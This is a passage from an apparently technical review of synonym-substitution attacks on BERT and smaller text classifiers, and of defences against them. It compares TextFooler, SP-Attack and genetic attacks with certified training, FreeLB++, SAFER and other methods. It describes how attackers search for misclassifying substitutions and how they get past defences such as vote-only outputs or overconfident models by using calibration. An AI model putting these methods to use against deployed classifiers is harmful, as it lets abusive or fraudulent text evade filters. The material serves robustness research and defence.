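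TextFooler's success also depends on comparing each new version of a text only with the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 and the sentence threshold to 0.9 lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%.

Morris and colleagues had set higher thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, because people then agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. On a five-point scale, ratings of whole texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28 with the original thresholds, and ratings on the three review datasets were between 3.94 and 4.18 with the higher ones. The word threshold had the larger effect on attack success. Without it, the strict attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 23%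 to 45% without the sentence threshold. Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept.

Similarity scores are a crude filter at any threshold. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The result is 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms of another sense of the word. Sentence similarity is a worse filter, because similarity scores stay at roughly 0.8 or more even after random common words replace up to ten words of a news item, and they hardly distinguish antonyms from synonyms.

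The same paper points out that the strict attack of Morris and colleagues mostly changes the endings of words, often ungrammatically, but some of these changes are still fair tests. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, BERT correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switches to positive when "films" replaces "film", which no reader would do. BERT therefore makes real errors under strict limits too, though on far fewer texts than the original success rates suggest.

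### Training on similar substitutes

Hauser and colleagues also examined why the substitutes make BERT misclassify texts. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occur a median of 736 times in the training set, and the substitutes a median of 18 times. The original word was relatively most frequent in the correct class in 67% of cases, but the substitute in only 25%, the rate expected by chance with four classes. The attack thus replaces common words that indicate the correct class with words that are rare or absent in the fine-tuning data, or that occur mostly in other classes.

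Their defence exposes BERT to more such words during training. For each batch of training texts, they use gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most for the answer. They replace each with a random word whose similarity to it is above 0.5, favouring less similar words, and train on both the original and altered texts. This augmentation takes much less computation than adversarial training because it does not search for the most damaging replacement. The table compares it with two forms of adversarial training, using TextFooler's success rates in per cent.

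| Training of BERT | Training time on AG News | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 19 minutes | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Augmentation with random substitutes | 5.5 hours | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Adversarial training on a fixed set of TextFooler's texts | 45 hours | 56.2 | 95.1 |
| Adversarial training with new texts made throughout | 160 hours | 34.5 | 59.5 |

The fixed set contained over 100,000 altered texts for AG News and nearly 180,000 for Yelp, but it helped only on AG News. Making new texts throughout training worked best on AG News. On Yelp, augmentation did better, though Hauser and colleagues had to stop the adversarial training early because it took too much computation. None of these methods lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.7 points, and augmentation slightly raised it on AG News.

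When the model classifies a text, the second part of the defence makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each (not counting stop words) with random similar words, and adds up the scores for each class across the copies. With both augmentation and averaging, TextFooler's success rate fell to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, while clean accuracy was 93.8% and 96.6%, respectively.

These low rates do not show that the combined system can withstand an attack, because the attacker searched against the model without averaging. Hauser and colleagues applied the averaging only to the texts that had fooled that model. They say that a black-box attacker would face the whole system, and they leave testing such an attack to future work.

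### Meaning and label

A substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If an attack turns "a riveting film" into "a riveting camera", the meaning is lost but the review is still positive, and a classifier that labels it negative is wrong. Hauser and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard than the one this section began with.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sets of reviews with nine word-level attacks. In an online questionnaire, 378 people labelled altered and original texts of up to 50 words as positive or negative, and rated from 1 to 4 how well other altered texts preserved the original meaning. The table shows the results for four attacks alongside the ratings of single substitutions that Hauser and colleagues collected.

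| Attack | Single substitutions rated above 5 of 7 in context | Altered texts given the correct label | Average rating for preserved meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, although they used different raters, different questions and mostly different texts. But they lead to very different conclusions about TextFooler. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of unaltered texts and 85.9% of TextFooler's, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of TextFooler's successes on reviews therefore expose real errors in the classifier, even though the texts are often clumsy. On BAE's texts, people did little better than if they had guessed between two labels.

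Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no effect on whether people chose the correct label. However, people found the meaning less clear and less well preserved when more words were changed. The formula of Hauser and colleagues, in which each additional change reduces the chance that a text is valid, may therefore be reasonable for meaning but not for labels.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* applies a third standard, the synonym lists in WordNet. PWWS replaced 26,600 words in its successful attacks on a BERT model for AG News. Of these, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym in a different sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym in the right sense and "urge" is not. The 30 words nearest to the original in the counter-fitted vectors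 include an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. BERT's 30 best predictions include an average of 0.08 if the original word is hidden and 0.14 if it is left in place. These figures probably understate the number of usable substitutes, because a word can fit without being a listed synonym, and software rather than a person decided which sense each text used.

The right standard depends on what the attacker wants. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) contrast someone who wants to get an insult past a filter with someone who writes a fake review. The insult only has to be understood, while the review also has to look as if a person wrote it. TextFooler's texts often don't look that way. In their study, one review it altered refers to "usa childish comedies" instead of "american teen comedies". In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues,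 people suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, against 21.4% of the unaltered ones.

### One-word changes

Later work at MIT suggests that BERT is fragile even if the attacker may change only one word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports how many of the successful attacks on BERT by older methods changed just one word. For TextFooler, the share was 17% on AG News and 49% on the MR film reviews. For BAE, it was 36% and 67%.

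These shares help explain the estimates of Hauser and colleagues. If 17% of TextFooler's successful attacks change one word and 24% of the substitutions are valid, then valid one-word attacks make up 4.1% of all successful attacks. The same calculation gives 1.1% for BAE. Both results are close to the full estimates, so almost all the attacks that the formula counts as valid are one-word attacks. On MR, where about half of TextFooler's attacks change one word, the share would be nearly 12%, so the 4% estimate should not be applied to short reviews.

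Xu and colleagues then designed SP-Attack, which changes at most one word. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the 50 words that change the most answers when inserted into training texts. It then tries these words at each position of a test text and picks a successful version that is fluent and similar to the original. The attack succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of texts from AG News and 93.5% of those from MR.

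SP-Attack can replace a word with one that is not a synonym, so it is not a word-substitution attack in the sense used so far. Its successes are real errors only if the altered text keeps its meaning. In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article for MIT's news service, Chandler (2025) describes a large language model that confirms that both versions mean the same. The paper itself describes a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 between sentence vectors, together with human ratings. The similarity threshold is weak evidence, because random common words often pass it. The human ratings are better evidence, since raters found that 87% of the altered AG News texts and 93% of the altered MR texts kept their original label. For TextFooler, the figures from the same raters were 80% and 69%.

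The 69% is well below the 92% agreement that Jin and colleagues found for TextFooler on MR, where the attack targeted an LSTM, so estimates of label preservation vary considerably between studies. Even so, the ratings of SP-Attack are hard to reconcile with Hauser and colleagues' claim that BERT is robust, because changing a single word can often make BERT misclassify a text whose label people consider unchanged. The narrower claim that BERT usually withstands replacement by close synonyms is easier to defend.

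Xu and colleagues' defence, SP-Defense, continues training a fine-tuned model on texts with one changed word. In half of each batch, the method uses gradients to select the most damaging replacement. The rest is a mixture of original texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with a word typical of another class. The table gives SP-Attack's success rate against BERT in per cent. A2T is the adversarial training method from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*.

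| Training of BERT | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 82.7 | 93.5 | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| Random one-word changes | 66.2 | 84.2 | 77.9 | 89.2 |
| A2T | 62.7 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| SP-Defense | 33.7 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 64.4 |

SP-Defense lowered the attack's success rate by 30 points on average and changed clean accuracy by at most slightly more than a point. But it was hardly better than A2T on SST-2, and it did not protect DistilBERT on MR, where the success rate was 73.2% before and 73.4% after. It also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and a third older attack in 20 of 24 tests. With the defense, changing one word still overturned more than 60% of BERT's correct answers on three of the four datasets.

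### Comparing models

Invalid examples lower the measured robustness of every model, but not necessarily by the same amount. The original TextFooler experiments suggest that they lower BERT's robustness more than that of the smaller networks. On AG News, the attack changed 15.2% of the words for the CNN, 18.6% for the LSTM and 22.0% for BERT. The similarity between the original and altered texts was 0.76 for the CNN, 0.63 for the LSTM and 0.57 for BERT. When a model is harder to fool, the attacker has to change more words, and the text is more likely to lose its meaning. BERT's lead over the CNN and the LSTM could therefore be larger under an attack that allowed only close synonyms.

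BERT's lead could also shrink once nonsensical substitutes are removed. Its pretraining data contained many rare words, which may help it handle odd replacements without making it any better at recognising true synonyms. Hauser and colleagues and Morris and colleagues tested their stricter limits only on BERT, so their results cannot show which of the two effects is stronger.

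## LSTMs and CNNs trained to resist synonym substitution

Huang and colleagues found that basic adversarial training did little to make a BiLSTM more robust. Other researchers have made small networks far harder to attack by training them against a known list of substitutes. Only the word vectors in these networks are pretrained, so the results show how much robustness training alone can provide. Under one widely used attack on film reviews, an LSTM trained this way classifies about twice as many reviews correctly as an undefended BERT model.

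### The genetic attack and its substitution set

Much of this work uses a genetic attack that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker keeps a population of altered versions of a text and repeatedly changes and combines them to find one the classifier gets wrong. Jia and colleagues ran the attack with a population of 60 for 40 rounds per text.

Jia and colleagues also fixed the substitution set in advance by looking up substitutes only for the original text and letting each word change at most once. The original attack looked up substitutes for the text as already altered, so a word could change several times and drift away from its first meaning. In the fixed set, a word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, excluding any beyond a set distance. A language model then rules out any substitute that makes the surrounding text much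 less probable. The attacker may change every word that still has a substitute.

### Training on bounds

Jia and colleagues passed GloVe vectors through a trainable layer and then through either a CNN or a bidirectional LSTM. They averaged the outputs over all words and classified the average with a small two-layer network. They deleted words that the counter-fitted vectors don't cover, because the attacker cannot replace those words and the classifier could have learned to rely on them.

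Their certified training starts from the box around each word's substitutes. Suppose that "great" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), "terrific" (0.8, 0.5) and "fine" (0.4, 0.3), all invented. The box then runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. For a unit in the next layer with weights a and bias b, and a box with lower corner ℓ and upper corner u, the output must lie between μ − r and μ + r, where

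$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{\top}(\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a|^{\top}(u - \ell)$$

With weights (2, −1) and no bias, this gives a range of 0.3 to 1.6. The three words actually produce 1.6, 1.1 and 0.5. The lower limit of 0.3 belongs to the corner (0.4, 0.5), where there is no word, so the range is safe but slightly too wide. The same calculation, repeated through all the layers, gives an upper limit on the loss, and training minimises a mixture of this limit and the ordinary loss:

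$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y) + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{upper}}(x,y)$$

On IMDB, κ rises to 0.8 during training while the boxes grow from single points to their full size. The trainable layer under the network is essential because it can move the word vectors so that the substitutes fit into tighter boxes. Without it, the CNN's proved accuracy never exceeded 52.2%.

The table shows percentage accuracy under the genetic attack on 1,000 random IMDB reviews. The figures in brackets are the percentages of reviews for which the bounds prove that no permitted combination of substitutes changes the model's correct prediction.

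| Training | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 (0.1) | 6.9 (0.0) |
| Augmentation with random substitutes | 35.2 (0.3) | 33.0 (0.0) |
| Certified training | 75.0 (74.2) | 64.7 (63.0) |

The proof shows that no attack using the same substitution set could lower the CNN's 75.0% accuracy by more than 0.8 points.

Augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each training text. Jia and colleagues also tried up to 64 copies for the CNN, but augmentation still performed far worse than certified training on these long reviews. The gap was small on the short sentences of SNLI, where an attention-based model scored 70.8% with augmentation and 73.7% with certified training.

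The LSTM gained less from certified training than the CNN did. Its bounds pass through one step per word, and any excess width can grow with each step. Ye and colleagues later outperformed earlier certified methods on IMDB with random substitutions, which avoid this layer-by-layer calculation.

Certified training also lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, which was the method's main drawback. The CNN reached only 86% accuracy even on unaltered training texts, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

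### Training on fast attacks

Jia and colleagues rejected ordinary adversarial training because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. Wang and colleagues removed most of that cost with an attack called fast gradient projection, which estimates how much a substitute ŵᵢ would raise the loss J if it replaced the word wᵢ:

$$(\hat{w}_i - w_i)\cdot\nabla_{w_i} J$$

The attacker uses one gradient calculation to score every substitute for every word, then makes the replacement with the highest score. It recalculates the gradient and repeats this until the model's prediction changes, replacing at most a quarter of the words. Attacking an LSTM on 200 AG News texts took 29 seconds, compared with about 13 hours for an improved genetic attack, which can revise earlier replacements.

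During training, Wang and colleagues generate new altered texts against the current model and give them the same weight as the originals. They also penalize any difference between the model's outputs on the two versions. The CNN has three convolutional layers, the LSTM has three layers of 128 cells, and the BiLSTM has one layer with 128 cells in each direction. The table gives percentages first for standard training, then for adversarial training. Clean accuracy is for the full test sets, and accuracy under the improved genetic attack is for 200 texts per dataset.

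| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, CNN | 92.3 → 91.8 | 30.0 → 88.0 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.6 → 92.0 | 26.5 → 88.0 |
| AG News, BiLSTM | 92.5 → 92.1 | 25.5 → 87.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.3 → 71.0 | 3.5 → 62.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 75.1 → 74.2 | 5.5 → 67.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 74.9 → 74.3 | 7.0 → 64.0 |

The AG News accuracies under attack were measured on only 200 texts, so their standard error after training is about two points, much smaller than the gains. Removing the penalty substantially lowered accuracy under attack on AG News, to 75.0% for the CNN and 83.0% for the LSTM. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that works well for images, left the CNN at 29.0%, no better than standard training.

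### Growth bounds

A newer approach needs no altered texts at all. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a "growth bound matrix" M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input j. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, the output can change by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

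Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which pushes the network to react less strongly. For the CNN, the matrix depends only on the weights, so the penalty doesn't require a list of synonyms.

Bouri and Saoud tested the method on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a genetic attack, again using eight neighbours per word. The table shows the results, in per cent, for this method and the two earlier ones.

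| Defence | CNN, clean | CNN, under attack | BiLSTM, clean | BiLSTM, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 2.6 | 89.1 | 1.6 |
| Certified training | 81.7 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 67.8 |
| Fast gradient projection | 85.0 | 66.8 | 85.1 | 75.5 |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 77.8 |

The growth-bound networks match or beat the others under attack. On Yahoo! Answers, the BiLSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 9.6% to 67.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.0%.

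The claims of certified robustness are less well supported than these results. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", but that number is the accuracy under a particle swarm attack, not a proved lower bound. Another attack, PWWS, reduced the same BiLSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. The LSTM's matrix also covers only one step of the network, so it doesn't bound the combined effect of substitutions throughout a review.

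Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for a model built on BERT, compared with 10.3% for BERT without a defence. The bound does not easily explain this result, because they derive matrices for LSTMs, CNNs and one other recurrent design, but not for BERT's own layers.

*S-GBT* (2026) adds a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. It reports accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB of 85.6% for a BiLSTM with 88.4% clean accuracy, and 83.0% for a CNN with 79.4% clean accuracy. The figures under attack exclude texts that each network already misclassified. As shares of all texts, they are roughly 76% and 66%, below the simpler method's 77.8% and 76.6%. The new bound is no tighter either, because it adds a second-derivative term to the sum above, which is already a valid bound by itself.

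### A defended LSTM against an undefended BERT

Dong and colleagues defended a bidirectional LSTM with ASCC, which trains on the most damaging weighted averages of each word's substitutes and favours averages close to a single real word. Xinshuai Dong also led the later paper *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, which tested BERT and RoBERTa under attack after standard fine-tuning. The two papers let us directly compare the effect of defensive training with the effects of model size and pretraining.

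Both papers report the same attack settings. They use 1,000 random IMDB test reviews, a population of 60 and 40 rounds, with the substitution set from Alzantot and colleagues and the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues used. Both also run PWWS with that substitution set but without the filter. The figures are percentage accuracy under attack.

| Model | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
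| LSTM, standard training | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| LSTM, ASCC | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| BERT, standard fine-tuning | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa, standard fine-tuning | 42.1 | 45.6 |

The defended LSTM leads BERT by 41 points under the genetic attack and 36 under PWWS, far more than the choice of reviews could explain. BERT's exact score under the genetic attack is less certain. In the appendix to the LSTM paper, Dong and colleagues report 16.4% for a normally fine-tuned BERT, and the stated settings don't explain why this is lower than the score used here. With the lower score, the LSTM's lead would be 63 points.

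Pretraining and size still matter, as BERT is 37 points ahead of the LSTM when neither has a defence. But training the LSTM against the substitution set gains 78 points, about twice as much. The LSTM's smaller size does not prevent robustness to this attack, since even adversarially fine-tuned versions of BERT score lower, at 73.9% to 77.2%.

Much of the LSTM's robustness comes from its word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors ASCC had produced and trained a new LSTM on them in the normal way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors. For a CNN, the figures were 72.0% and 8.6%. GloVe's pretraining on a vast amount of text had evidently not made the vectors of words and their substitutes similar enough for the classifier to treat them alike.

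If a model gives the same vector to all words linked in the attacker's synonym list, no substitution from that list can affect it. Dong and colleagues report 71.3% accuracy for such a model, both with and without an attack, which is also far above BERT's 38.1%. Yet this method merges words with very different meanings, because chains of synonyms connect them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A large part of the LSTM's lead over BERT may therefore come from the use of the attacker's list in training, rather than from a better representation of meaning.

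### Lower clean accuracy and a known list

ASCC lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy on IMDB from 88.5% to 82.5%, while certified training lowered it to 76.8%. A normally fine-tuned BERT had 92.2% clean accuracy in the same paper. If BERT's accuracy under attack is 38.1%, the ASCC-trained LSTM makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the reviews. With the lower estimate of 16.4% for BERT under attack, the threshold is about 13%. A spam filter may well face that many attacks, but a company that sorts ordinary customer reviews probably does not.

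The loss of clean accuracy also varies with the task and network. Wang and colleagues' own method reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but certified training reduced their LSTM's clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers from 75.1% to 51.2%. Under the improved genetic attack, the LSTM with certified training had an accuracy of 31.5%, less than half of what their own method achieved.

Defenders who know the substitution set have a larger advantage than real defenders usually would. Jia and colleagues train against all eight neighbours of each word, and the language-model filter then leaves the attacker only some of them. The proof for their CNN does not cover substitutes outside those eight. Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the set, since attackers can choose their own synonyms. They list an accuracy of only 19.4% for a BERT model trained with ASCC under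 TextFooler, which considers up to 50 candidates per word, though TextFooler also searches differently.

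## Eleven defences compared on one BERT model

Most of the small networks in the previous section trained against the same list of substitutes that the attacker later used. Li and colleagues removed that advantage when they trained BERT with eleven defences and ran the same attacks, under the same limits, against each one. Earlier papers had each chosen their own attacks and limits, so nobody could tell which defence worked best. In this comparison, the best was FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5% on AG News and from 10.3% to 45.3% on IMDB, without lowering clean accuracy.

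However, further tests by Li and colleagues, and later work on overconfident models, show that accuracy under attack can also rise by tens of points in ways that would do little to protect a deployed classifier.

### Rules for attackers and defenders

Li and colleagues put four limits on every attacker:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity between original and altered text | 0.84 | 0.84 |
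| Maximum number of substitutes per word | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Maximum number of queries | 50 per word of text | 50 per word of text |

An attacker can therefore change about 13 words in an average news item (44 words) and 20 in an average review (208 words). Without a cap, some attacks change every word in a text. Li and colleagues chose 50 substitutes because longer lists barely lowered BERT's accuracy further and added words less likely to be synonyms.

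The query limit is enough for a greedy attack, which tries each substitute for each word once. But genetic and particle swarm attacks did poorly under it in preliminary tests, and Li and colleagues left them out. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about attacks that use more queries. The limits on changes to the text are also looser than human raters supported in the studies described earlier, so some successful attacks will have changed the meaning.

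Defenders are not allowed to see the attackers' synonym list, because real attackers choose their own synonyms. Li and colleagues built the attackers' list from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' list from GloVe. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contains 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

### Searching around the word vectors

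FreeLB++ builds on PGD (projected gradient descent), a method from image recognition. PGD looks for the most damaging shift δ of a text's word vectors X by taking several small steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing g by its length makes every step α long. If a step leaves the ball of radius ε around the original text, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. The model then trains on the shifted vectors.

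*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trains the model on every point along this search path, not only the last. Computing each step also yields the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and updates the model once. It was designed to improve clean accuracy rather than security, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

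Zhu and colleagues argued that their adversary is strictly stronger than one that replaces words, because it can move a vector to places where no word lies. That holds only if the ball is big enough to contain the attacker's texts. Its radius ε limits the length of δ for the whole text, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of the word vectors. Replacing 13 words, each with a substitute at distance d, therefore moves the text by √13 × d, or about 3.6d, which is outside any ball with a smaller radius.

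FreeLB++ drops the projection and takes more steps. From a starting point near zero, the shift after t steps then satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\alpha$$

so the number of steps sets the size of the region. With steps of 0.03, for example, a limit of ε = 0.1 starts to bind at the fourth step, and further steps cannot take the search any farther out. Without the limit, five steps can reach a distance of 0.15 and 30 steps a distance of 0.9. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

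They also varied the limit by itself. On AG News, going from ε = 0.01 to no limit raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB and from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 45.3% for PGD but fell from 43.6% to 42.5% for FreeLB. Accuracy under attack rose with more steps, peaking at 30 for FreeLB++ and 10 for the equivalent version of PGD, then fell, possibly because the shifted texts had become too unlike real ones.

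Part of the gap between FreeLB and FreeLB++ could come from an unusually tight limit, ε, on the size of FreeLB's perturbations. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical value of ε, whereas *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) gives FreeLB's original settings as 0.15 to 0.6 with three steps.

### The scores

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in per cent. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts per dataset. Augmentation adds texts altered by an attack to the training data, and MixADA also trains on mixtures of examples. TA-VAT and InfoBERT shift word vectors, as PGD does. DNE is the convex-hull method of Zhou and colleagues, ASCC is the convex-hull method of Dong and colleagues, and SAFER is the random-substitution method of Ye and colleagues. RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them. SAFER and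 RanMASK classify 100 altered copies of each AG News text and 16 of each IMDB text, then average the scores.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
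| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
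| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB, so it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that is the main drawback of certified training for LSTMs and CNNs. It is clearly the best defence against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, six other defences did better on AG News, and its lead over SAFER on IMDB is only 1.4 points, less than the sampling error on 1,000 reviews. So Li and colleagues' claim that it beats every other defence on IMDB by a large margin under all attacks is too strong.

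Augmentation did well on short news items and poorly on long reviews, where a fixed set of altered texts covers a far smaller share of the possible word combinations. It also has an advantage over most of the other methods, because it uses the defender's knowledge or guess about which attack to generate the texts with. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler overturned 46% of BERT's correct answers on AG News and 51% on IMDB.

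### Giving the defender the attacker's list

Li and colleagues then trained three defences with the attacker's substitution set. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case.

The model does resist those particular words better, but 11 to 16 points of protection disappear when the attacker uses a different synonym list. None of the three defences reached the 51.5% of FreeLB++, which uses no list.

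Some researchers have looked for defences that don't need a list. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove the single direction in which each text's final-layer vectors vary most, then fine-tune as usual. They report better robustness on eight datasets, with similar accuracy on unattacked text.

### Votes instead of scores

Li and colleagues averaged the scores of SAFER's copies in the main comparison, but SAFER can also take a vote among the copies and use each class's share of the votes as its probability. On AG News, switching from averaging to voting raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.3%.

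Voting works so well because it hides from the attacker how much each replacement helps. Suppose a replacement lowers the average probability of the right class from 0.95 to 0.80. An attacker who sees averages keeps that replacement. With voting, all 100 copies may still vote for the right class, so the output stays at 100% and the replacement looks useless. TextFooler then tries another word, even though the replacement brought the text much closer to an error.

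RanMASK showed the same effect when it hid only 5% of the words, with voting raising its score from 21.5% to 68.6%. When it hid 90%, voting added just 10 points, from 37.9% to 47.9%. With so few words visible, the masked copies probably disagree more often, so the attacker can still use changes in the vote count to guide its search.

A service that returned only votes would stop this version of TextFooler in many cases. An attacker could switch to a search that needs only the final answer, though such searches are harder. Li and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to compare voting defences with the others and advised researchers to average the scores instead.

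### Overconfident models

A single model can hide the signal too, if it is almost certain of every answer. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose. A classifier turns its raw scores for the classes, called logits, into probabilities, and a temperature T controls how extreme those probabilities are:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

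Suppose a model gives a review logits of 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". At temperature T = 1, the probability of "positive" is 0.982. A substitution that lowers the first logit to 3 reduces this to 0.953, and the attacker notices. At T = 0.1, dividing by T makes the first logit 40 before the substitution and 30 after it. Both probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attacker sees no difference, but the model is as easy to fool as before, because the temperature never changes which class has the highest score.

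Raina and colleagues tested this on the MR film reviews with DeBERTa, a later encoder of the same general type as BERT. Raising the model's confidence lifted its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. It also largely scrambled the attack's ranking of the words, which had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ranking for the normal model (1 would mean an identical order).

The same thing can happen by accident. Some training methods use gradient normalisation, which rescales every update of the model's parameters to the same length. In these experiments, it raised the models' average confidence above 99.9% with little effect on clean accuracy.

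An attacker can undo the effect with temperature scaling. The attacker uses some labelled texts to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the true labels, then attacks the rescaled model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, since both predict the same class. The table shows DeBERTa's percentage accuracy on MR under TextFooler before and after this calibration. The augmentation here used misspelled texts, not synonyms.

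| Training | Ordinary attack | Attack after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Standard, confidence raised afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Standard, with gradient normalisation | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| Augmentation | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| ASCC | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 54.3 | 15.1 |
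| Temperature of 200 during training, with gradient normalisation | 56.6 | 26.8 |

Only the modest gains remain. PGD and FreeLB each add about two points under TextFooler, though for FreeLB that is close to the variation between training runs. They add more under PWWS, where calibrated accuracy was 26.7% for PGD and 24.4% for FreeLB, against 20.5% for the standard model. ASCC did worse than no defence under TextFooler and slightly better under PWWS.

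Reusing texts that fooled a normal model is a much weaker check than calibration. One overconfident model had 56.5% accuracy under a direct attack. Reused texts lowered this only to 52.5%, while calibration lowered it to 18.4%.

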